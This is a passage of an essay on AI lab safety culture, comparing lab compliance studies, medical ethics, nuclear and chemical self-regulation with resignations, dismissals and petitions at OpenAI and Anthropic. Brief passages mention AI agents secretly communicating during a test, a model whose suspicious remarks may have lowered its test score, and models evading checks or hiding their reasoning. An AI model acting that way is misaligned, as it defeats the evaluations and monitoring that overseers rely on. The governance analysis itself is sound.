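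The researchers' interviews with safety staff suggested that well-funded professors paid less attention to inspection reports and were often away from the laboratory. But a well-funded laboratory may also have more equipment and chemicals, and so more that can be out of order. When the researchers compared each laboratory with itself over time, the estimated link with funding was slightly larger but less precise, so it could more easily have been due to chance. Still, these figures come from inspectors rather than self-reports, and they give little support to the idea that senior scientists can be left to set the example.

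### Safety managers who worked through relationships

Eastern nevertheless kept most of its laboratories reasonably close to the rules. Drawing on six years of observation there, Huising and Silbey (2011) attributed this in *Governing the gap* less to the management system than to the front-line compliance staff. They called the staff's approach relational regulation. It assumes that no written procedure can fit every situation in a laboratory, so someone has to keep adjusting practice and rules to each other.

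The staff who did this talked openly about where practice fell short. They asked anyone who might know why, in any department, then combined the different accounts and arranged a practical solution that the scientists could accept. They aimed to keep the laboratory acceptably close to the regulation, or "close to compliant".

*Why do laws need to be practical?* (Silbey, 2019) describes a coordinator in Eastern's biology department who, within two months of starting, was handling crises and reorganising dangerous practices with very little resistance. She could not dismiss a professor, but she knew the department, and people there had become comfortable with her.

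Such work needs favourable conditions. Huising and Silbey found it where staff faced outside pressure, had unscheduled time, and worked for managers who did not control every detail. A company that filled its safety staff's week with required reports would leave them too little time to find out what is going on.

Relational regulation leaves little evidence for an outsider to examine. Even Eastern's senior managers did not see how front-line staff kept laboratories close to the rules. An accommodation that makes sense for a mislabelled bottle could also begin the kind of drift that led NASA to accept damaged seals. Which of these happens depends on whether someone keeps comparing practice with the original rule, and a regulator cannot learn that from a list of completed training courses.

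### Chemists, biologists and outside inspectors

Silbey found that biologists and chemists at Eastern responded very differently to the same rules, although their departments had similar hazards and together produced about 70% of the university's hazardous waste. She had expected laboratories to differ according to how dangerous or well organised they were, and was surprised that the main division was between disciplines.

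The biologists saw the new safety system as outside science. They said their students needed the time for research, and one asked why the department couldn't just refuse. After the university promised to pay for safety coordinators, the biologists became cooperative. They wanted a coordinator who answered to the central administration, because they doubted that a member of the department could tell a senior professor that his laboratory was dirty. They were happy with standard inspection forms and asked for a poster of the ten most important rules.

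The chemists saw safety as part of doing chemistry well. One told a biologist, "We can't be scientists in one way and environmental citizens in another." Their department already inspected every laboratory twice a year without notice, sending a professor and a graduate student each time. The inspections had grown out of an earlier federal rule that let laboratories write their own safety plans. The professor in charge had involved students in writing the department's rules because he thought people would follow rules they had helped to make. The chemists objected to the ten-rule poster, saying people would ignore every rule not on it.

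Silbey traced the difference partly to history. Chemists have worked with fumes and fire for centuries, and built their laboratories with those hazards in mind. Many of their students go on to companies with strict safety rules, and one chemist said the department did not want to be embarrassed when it sent students to DuPont. Molecular biology is much younger, and its laboratories usually have permanent managers and technicians, so professors can delegate safety to them.

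The chemists' pride in safety made them harder for outsiders to supervise. They said the central safety staff did not know enough chemistry to recognise an unusual hazard, and for about six months they refused to use a standard inspection form. They eventually let a member of the central staff join one of their two yearly inspections. One of the university's lawyers thought they were an organisational problem rather than a safety problem. He may have been right about that department, but its confidence alone was not evidence of safety, and Sangji also suffered her burns in a chemistry laboratory.

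Both departments eventually complied, which suggests that a regulator can succeed whether or not the profession is enthusiastic. Scientists who see safety as their own responsibility are likely to do more safety work unprompted, but also to resent being inspected. If they see it as someone else's responsibility, they may accept an inspector more readily but leave the work to her.

### Which AI safety rules protect researchers' own work

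If AI researchers behave like the scientists in these laboratories, what they themselves lose when someone breaks a safety rule should predict whether they will follow it willingly. None of these studies covered an AI company, so the predictions that follow are only inferences.

Some rules protect researchers' own results, so researchers have reason to follow them strictly even if they never think about public safety. Developers try to keep test questions out of a model's training data, much as biologists keep bacteria out of a cell culture, because a model that has already seen the answers will get a meaningless score. Isolating AI agents during a test also protects the results. When OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate in July 2026, they endangered another company and spoiled the evaluation. A reliable log of who ran which experiment helps colleagues find the source of a fault, as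 the radiation log did.

Researchers have mixed incentives to follow security rules. They want to prevent theft of a trained model because they would lose years of work to a rival. But an individual researcher is inconvenienced by locked-down computers every day and may never experience a theft. She might follow the rules when the danger seems real to her, as the biologists did with lab coats.

Other rules mainly protect strangers. An engineer who weakens the safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon does not harm her own experiments, and may please customers who were tired of refusals. Giving outside evaluators enough time before a release delays the product, though it may also uncover faults the developer wants to know about. If AI researchers behave like laboratory scientists, these are the rules they are most likely to treat as discretionary, and the ones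 for which a regulator has most reason to require outside checks.

Compliance with incident reporting rules may be even worse, because researchers' loyalty to one another can discourage reporting. A team might prefer to quietly fix an incident that California requires the company to report, as the scientists did with their spills, especially if a report would stop the project or embarrass a colleague. Even researchers who sincerely care about safety could keep the regulator from learning how often incidents happen.

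People in a company can also see the same rule differently. A tester whose job is to find dangerous abilities fails at it if she misses one, while a colleague who is trying to finish the model may see the test as an interruption. A survey that reported the average commitment to safety across the whole company would hide this difference, and it matters a good deal which of the two can stop a release.

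A profession's values can change, as chemists' did, and AI researchers might come to regard protecting strangers as part of doing good research. But chemists had a strong incentive to learn, because a chemist who neglected ventilation breathed the fumes himself. AI researchers have a weaker incentive, because one who underestimates how much a model could help a poisoner will probably never meet the victims.

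In the release decision, a tester who cares about accurate measurement has a professional reason to repeat the test after seeing the model's suspicious remarks, because the score of 17 may be wrong. If the second score is 23, the company must spend three months building safeguards to protect people outside it. Her pride in measuring well gives her no reason to defend that delay, so she will defend it only if her profession also expects her to protect those people.

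## Professional norms inside AI laboratories

A doctor who delays a treatment to protect her patients can expect other doctors to back her, because their profession puts patients before the hospital's income. By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to those of medical ethics, such as respecting people's autonomy and preventing harm. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that such principles would be less effective in AI than in medicine because AI development lacked common aims and duties to the people it serves, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods of putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. AI development still lacked most of these in 2026.

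### Four differences from medicine

A doctor's first duty is to her patient, and she may have to defend the patient's interests against her employer. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Their customers and the people their products affect often want different things, and Mittelstadt pointed out that employees of private companies owe their main duty to shareholders. He acknowledged that hospitals also have to balance their budgets, but thought that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients' interests to do so.

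California and the European Union have since narrowed this difference a little by requiring developers to manage catastrophic risks. But those duties fall on the company, so a researcher who ignored the safety of strangers would not be breaking a professional duty of her own. A company's stated mission could give researchers a common aim instead. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The company created a team to promote this mission in 2024 but has since moved its seven members to other work, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

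Medicine also has a long history of learning from its own scandals. Experiments by Nazi doctors led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The abusive Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States contributed to new research rules in the 1970s. Mittelstadt thought that AI had been through nothing similar, and that its developers came from too many disciplines to share an idea of what a good AI developer is.

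The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may prove to be such an event, but at least one specific norm had begun to form before it. In 2025, researchers including leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a paper urging developers to preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, according to a Wall Street Journal article that appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. This norm is much more definite than a promise to be fair or responsible, because a colleague at any company can recognise a design that hides a model's reasoning and object to it.

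Hospitals put principles into practice through ethics committees, accreditation and precedents from earlier cases. When Mittelstadt wrote, people had tried methods of building ethical values into technology mostly in universities. AI companies now have safety frameworks, thresholds and system cards, but nobody has shown that these methods will work for much more capable models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A conscientious surgeon can usually follow a procedure that others have tested, but a conscientious AI researcher may not have one. Professional norms cannot supply the missing method, though they can oblige researchers to say that it is missing.

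Accountability has changed least for individuals. SB 53, the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act all regulate developers, but none of them requires researchers to hold a licence they could lose for negligence. Mittelstadt cited a review of earlier research which found that a code of ethics had a discernible effect on unethical behaviour only where organisations made it part of their culture and enforced it.

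Mittelstadt suggested licensing people who develop high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police. In the release decision, a licence would make it harder for a manager to replace the two doubters, because anyone who signed in their place would risk their own career. But a licensing board would need a standard of competent testing to judge that person by, and the field still disagrees about what that standard should be. Mittelstadt also warned that focusing on unethical individuals can divert attention from unethical companies.

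AI researchers meet only part of Freidson's definition of a profession. Their work is specialised, requires considerable judgement and is hard for outsiders to assess, but they do not control who may practise and cannot discipline one another. They could still share norms, since an occupation can have standards before it has institutions to enforce them. The best evidence of shared norms would be cases in which researchers followed one against their own interests.

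### Resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to his team, which worked on controlling future systems, but he said the team was struggling to get enough. The company dissolved the team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied to Leike that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

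Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures of people known for their concern about safety, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks. The Center for AI Policy noted that under OpenAI's terms at the time, former employees who explained why they had resigned were probably giving up millions of dollars in shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up his shares so that he could criticise the company. In August 2024 he estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, he described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

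Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, more because of the race between companies than because of the treatment of one team. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model acquires its basic abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, had switched to safety research a week before he resigned, and left two months before he would have received his shares.

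Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". In the thread quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to move fast but, as Stanciuc emphasised, did not call it fake. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic was doing its best, and he did not resign.

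### Robinson's case for borrowing from airports and power stations

David Robinson, who left OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, was mainly concerned with how OpenAI worked day to day. In his three and a half years there, he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which Mowshowitz quoted at length.

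Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. He thought this had worked for chatbots but was too risky for agents that act in the world. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports. In an interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The flight is still safe because other checks at the airport catch the mistake. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also called for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

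OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. It added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". There is some evidence for this. Around the time Robinson left, the company cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns, The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

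Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist and the former head of its mission alignment team, accepted much of the criticism. He called Robinson's central point, that AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields, "substantial and correct". But he presented the problem as recent, writing that practices that had worked for the models of a year earlier were no longer enough and that every organisation had to improve. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was harsher. He regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment because it had given companies licence to ship products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry would have learned this through iterative deployment.

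Robinson's evidence about his colleagues is limited to the people he happened to meet, and OpenAI could settle the question by saying how many safety engineers it has hired from other industries. Experience in those industries does not guarantee safety either, as NASA's acceptance of damaged seals showed. Mowshowitz thought the practices Robinson wanted would be a great improvement but would not be enough for AI more capable than people, because a company cannot rely on adding checks if the model is better at evading them than people are at designing them. Robinson's request for new science suggests that he partly agreed.

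Robinson's example of the mechanic is also useful because it doesn't depend on the mechanic's character. Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture, but much of his remedy would protect the public from a careless employee as well as a tired one. For the release decision, the equivalent would be a second team that repeats the test without knowing the first team's score. That team would cost money and take time, so managers would still have to care enough about safety to fund it.

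### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak were lead authors of the 2025 paper on preserving models' chain of thought, and Wang was a co-author. All three had warned the company about new designs that might make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

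The two sides agree on some of what happened. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Hindustan Times reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. About a week later, the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

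OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a note published on 9 October and quoted in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in public, but did not say what it was. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that they had valued the three researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

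The researchers gave a different account, and each said the company had given them a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models.

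Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the proposal and had removed the company's secrets first.

Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

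These statements don't establish why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. Nobody disputes that OpenAI investigated leaks or that some of the researchers used disappearing messages. But OpenAI has not published its evidence of a more serious breach, and the researchers cannot prove that they never leaked anything. The two accounts could both be partly true, because a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. To rule that out, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI had treated employees who did the same things but had not annoyed it. Balesni later said that part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation after an exhausting summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

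The effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three fired researchers asked the company to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside it, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between its researchers and the rest of the field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, objected that the company would have said this whether or not it was true.

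The case shows how discipline works without an organized profession. A doctor accused of misusing confidential information might have to answer to a medical board, which could hear both sides and publish its reasons. OpenAI, as the employer, made the rule, investigated the breach, decided the penalty and withheld the details. Without an independent hearing, other researchers cannot learn from the case which kinds of cooperation with an auditor count as misconduct.

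### Petitions and headcounts

A few resignations and dismissals reveal little about the thousands of employees who stayed. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) offers broader evidence. Its signatories ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. At one point 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed it. Wang later put the number at 1,386, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading laboratories.

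The statement suggests that many employees share a serious worry, but it is weak evidence of a norm. The signatories asked a government to act and did not promise to refuse any work. Signing did not require much courage either, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and both companies endorsed it. The signatories also disagreed among themselves. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Achiam did not know what form the tools should take.

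A survey like the Dutch one on research misconduct would be more informative if it asked a random sample of AI researchers what they would refuse to do and what they thought their colleagues would refuse to do. For example, if 80% would refuse to sign a misleading safety statement but most expected their colleagues to sign it, a company would probably have little trouble finding people to sign it.

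Another approach is to count the people who work on safety. In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist, in an article carried by Mint, published an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The companies had declined to give the columnist their own figures.

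Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It tried to count generously, including people with vague job titles, researchers on temporary fellowships and even outsiders paid through schemes for finding faults. It probably still missed people whose work does not appear online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but again gave no numbers of their own, and xAI did not respond. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose daily job is to reduce risk, because safety was part of all its main teams' work.

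Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. The chemists Silbey studied treated safety as part of doing chemistry well, so counting their department's safety officers would have missed most of their safety work. But the biologists, who left safety to someone else, could have made the same claim, and outsiders cannot tell which department an AI company resembles. Even if Glass.ai found only a third of the relevant people, the true share would be about 10%.

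The right share isn't obvious. Small teams can do a lot, and the columnist noted that about a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's prizewinning work on the structure of proteins. A headcount also doesn't show whether anyone on the team can delay a release. If regulators rewarded a high number, companies could quickly raise it by changing job titles.

### What resignations are evidence of

Resigning is better evidence of conviction than signing a statement, because people who resign usually lose something. Coxon and Kokotajlo both gave up shares, and Leike apparently risked his. All three acted on their standards in public, where colleagues could judge their reasons.

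But a standard that one person holds strongly is not necessarily a professional norm. Leike objected to his team's lack of resources, Coxon to the race itself and Robinson to the lack of redundancy. Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI earlier in 2026, warned that it was designing its models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare. These complaints are compatible, but no single rule covers them all. Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger but drew opposite conclusions about whether to stay. In medicine, by contrast, a doctor who thought a treatment might kill the patient and had no plan to prevent it would usually know that her colleagues expected her to stop.

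Resignations also suggest that people who held these standards could not get their companies to follow them. Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Their testimony is one-sided, because people who win an argument seldom resign over it. An employee who persuaded her manager to postpone a launch would probably stay, and the public might never hear about it. The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra may have involved such employees.

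Each departure also removes someone who might have objected to the next release. Suppose four members of a ten-person testing team would refuse to sign a doubtful safety statement, and the company needs seven signatures to release the model. It would have to persuade at least one of the four. If two of them resign in protest and the company replaces them with people who would sign, it has eight willing signatories and can ignore the remaining two. The resignations would be strong evidence that some of the team had held the norm, but they would make the team's future signatures less trustworthy.

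When someone resigns from a laboratory, the norm they upheld does not always leave the industry. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to safety research at Anthropic, so a rival gained part of what OpenAI lost. Coxon left the industry, but his resignation may still have influenced it. Altman and Amodei both publicly supported slowing down AI development soon afterwards. However, Amodei had already signed the July statement, and supporting a slowdown in public is easier than carrying it out. A regulator should therefore probably treat a cluster of resignations as an imperfect warning sign and a reason to go in and ask questions.

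### Bargaining power and shares

Staff may be able to influence a company without resigning if it fears that they will. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that criticism of AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. Many employees want to do the right thing, and companies fear that staff who see them as villains will leave and that others will refuse to join. This pressure can also work faster than legislation. Coxon's career fits the argument. Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it recruit him from OpenAI, and he left when he stopped believing that the reputation was enough.

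Employee protests have sometimes changed technology companies' decisions. Mittelstadt drew some hope from protests at Google, which decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract that had upset its employees. But he also cited claims by organisers of a later walkout that the company had retaliated against them.

The most dramatic use of staff power at an AI company came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. According to Transformer, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he soon returned. Leike, Kokotajlo and two others who later left appear not to have signed, although Leike did call on the board to resign. Employees clearly had the power to overturn a decision by the board that was supposed to control the company. They did not use that power to make the company more cautious, but the letter is not good evidence that they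 wanted it to move faster, since many may just have thought that the board had behaved badly.

Staff can also use their power only over decisions they know about. Wiblin complained that Anthropic had privately promoted a draft federal AI law, which made it hard for its employees to object. In his view, the draft would have made it extremely difficult for the government to stop a dangerous project. After the text leaked and drew heavy criticism, the company said it would rewrite part of the draft. Wiblin urged Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure, but without the leak, most of them presumably could have done nothing.

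The main objection to relying on staff is that they gain financially when the company moves fast. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and a delayed model could lower the price. Suppose a tester owns shares worth $2 million and expects a three-month delay to reduce their value by 5%. Refusing to sign would cost her $100,000. If the delay would prevent a scandal that would halve the value of her shares, she would gain financially by refusing only if she thought the chance of that scandal was above 10%. Most people would want her to refuse at a much lower chance of serious harm to strangers, but that harm affects her financial calculation only through the share price.

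The figures are invented, and the resignations show that some people will give up large sums, but the people who resign are not representative. Financial interest may help explain why more than a thousand employees signed a petition for tools that could pace the whole industry, while only a few left or publicly refused to work. If every company slowed down together, none would lose ground to its rivals, and employees' shares would probably lose less value than if their company stopped alone. The signatories can still be sincere. There is also a good safety argument for coordination, because a company that stopped alone might leave the lead to a more reckless one. But their support for developing such tools is poor evidence of how they would act if they had to delay their own company's model next month.

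Staff power could also be temporary. Companies give way to researchers partly because skilled people are scarce, but *Pacing the Frontier* warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company that needed fewer researchers would have less reason to fear losing the ones who object.

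## Ways to combine measurement with professional norms

Staff who are losing their bargaining power need someone outside the company to act on what they know, and outsiders who measure a company need staff to tell them what their measurements miss. Three theories of accountability offer ways to bring the two groups together, and they differ mainly in how suspicious outsiders should be at the start.

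### Informed judgement in place of indicators

In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill complained that British regulators chose indicators because they were easy to measure and control, even when they were poor measures of quality. A school could improve its results by switching to an examination board with easier papers, even if the course was worse. What she called intelligent accountability would give an institution some freedom to govern itself in its own way, within a framework of financial and other reporting. The institution would then have to account for its successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. Universities once relied more on external examiners to play this role, but the examiners lost influence when the government introduced central assessments of teaching.

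For an AI developer, this could mean that a few experienced outside testers read the transcripts, question the staff and publish a reasoned opinion. They would consider the score of 17 in the release decision, but the score alone would not determine it.

A sceptic might suspect that professionals like this idea because they would rather answer to people like themselves. O'Neill (2005), in *A View from Near Abroad*, replied that people can object to badly designed methods of accountability, which can damage the work, without resisting accountability itself. That is true, but a regulator cannot easily tell whether a complaint is about the method or about being held accountable at all.

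A harder problem is who would judge the judges, and O'Neill conceded that it has no complete answer. In AI, many of the people able to assess a developer's tests used to work for a developer or might want to in future. Even experienced judges could make the same mistake as NASA's senior reviewers if they depended on the developer for information, so they would need to run some tests of their own.

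### Persuasion first, then penalties

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator start by assuming a company is willing to comply. They pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator explains and persuades. If that fails, it moves up to a warning, then a fine, then prosecution, and finally suspending or revoking the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

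The pyramid is meant to keep regulators from punishing every fault, which may antagonise people who were trying to do well, and from relying only on persuasion, which would make them easy to exploit. Conscientious staff can then tell their managers that the regulator will be reasonable if the company is honest and severe if it is not.

Persuasion at the base works on an unwilling company only if the company believes the regulator would impose the penalties at the top. Suppose a developer would save $50 million by ignoring a request for more testing. If the worst penalty is a $1 million fine, the developer still gains $49 million by ignoring the request. If the regulator could also suspend a model that earns $10 million a day for 30 days, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance of this, the suspension adds an expected cost of $60 million, so running the tests is cheaper. At a 10% chance,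 the suspension adds an expected cost of $30 million, and ignoring the request is cheaper again.

By this standard, California's strongest sanction is too weak, since SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows stronger sanctions. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and can require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

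The main objection to the pyramid is regulatory capture, in which a regulator who spends years cooperating with a company may come to share its point of view. A hostile report on American nuclear power, the Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), claimed that many observers thought this had happened to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A later case lends the claim some support. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they drafted an emergency order to shut it down. In a report covered by SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, the NRC's inspector general said that senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances. The following February, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel.

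Ayres and Braithwaite proposed countering regulatory capture by giving public interest groups access to everything the regulator sees, a place in its negotiations with the company, and the ability to go to court if the regulator failed to act. With AI, some of that information would be dangerous, such as transcripts in which a model explains how to make a pathogen, so the groups would need vetting and secure facilities.

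The pyramid also works only if the regulator gets a second chance. A company that files a late report can be warned and do better next time, but a warning is no use after a model has helped someone cause an epidemic. For decisions that carry such risks, a regulator would have to start near the top of the pyramid.

### Choosing people who share the aim

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, questioned whether accountability should depend on penalties at all. She contrasted two ways for voters to get what they want from a politician. They can assume that the politician's interests conflict with theirs, then monitor her and punish her when she strays. Or they can choose someone who already wants what they want and has a verifiable reputation for honesty and competence, then monitor her little. The second way is efficient when people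 face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly, as is largely true of people testing a new AI model.

Whether it is better to vet testers or check their work depends on how hard the work is to monitor. Suppose a public body appoints testers from a pool in which 20% would always shade their results to please a company. If it vets candidates and rejects three-quarters of these people and nobody else, about 6% of the testers it appoints will be dishonest. If it instead checks finished work but catches and corrects only one shaded result in ten, 18% of its results will be wrong. Checks that caught nine in ten would leave only 2% wrong, which is better than vetting. Checking was the obvious choice in Gujarat, where a technician could repeat a reading, but it is a much less obvious choice for a test of a model's hidden abilities.

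The choice also depends on how many people share the aim. If half of the pool were dishonest, the same vetting would leave 20% of testers dishonest. *Against Accountability* (Mansbridge, 2010) drew a similar conclusion about governments. It recommended a core of people chosen for their motives and a periphery of sanctions, which should be larger where there is more corruption. *A Contingency Theory of Accountability* (Mansbridge, 2014) extended the argument, concluding that accountability based on trust suits agents who already share the aim and sanctions suit those who do not.

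Mansbridge's theory is hard to apply to AI because the public does not choose the testers. Their employer does, and it may select for loyalty. The public also has no verifiable reputation to judge them by, since it learns little from resignations and petitions about the people who stay. Mansbridge also expected voters to replace representatives whose aims had drifted from the voters' own, which requires someone to notice the drift. Her theory is therefore more useful for choosing evaluators, whom a public body could appoint, than for deciding whether to trust a company's own staff.

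### Nuclear operators and their peers

American nuclear operators have combined peer judgement with outside authority for decades. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced people to inspect its members' plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than 100 interviews, describes how INPO became a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. As the title suggests, each company knew that an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

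Much of INPO's power comes from embarrassment. Chief executives must attend a meeting on its inspection results, where those with poorly performing plants must explain to the others what went wrong and what they plan to do. One executive told Claims Journal (2010), "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." The other chief executives are harder to mislead than legislators because they know how a plant runs, and they have a strong interest in the answer.

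INPO also relied on the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", as well as on embarrassment. Twice it passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered the plant to shut down.

According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's president told the commission investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill that plants had gone from producing 63% of their potential output to 91%, and from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. It is hard to tell how much of this large improvement was due to INPO, because every American nuclear operator belonged to it and there was no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and companies had a financial reason to raise output whatever INPO did. Peer inspection and public regulation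 both failed to stop the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which was an INPO member.

*Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter in the report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, called the oil industry's commitment to changing its safety culture most crucial. It also asked for more effective government oversight, rather than treating self-regulation as a substitute for it.

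### Chemical companies without an enforcer

The American chemical industry had similar reasons to regulate itself. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care, which had ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

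The codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff, but did not require any particular level of performance. The code on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could arguably satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to verify the report, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of punishment was partly due to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may punish one another.

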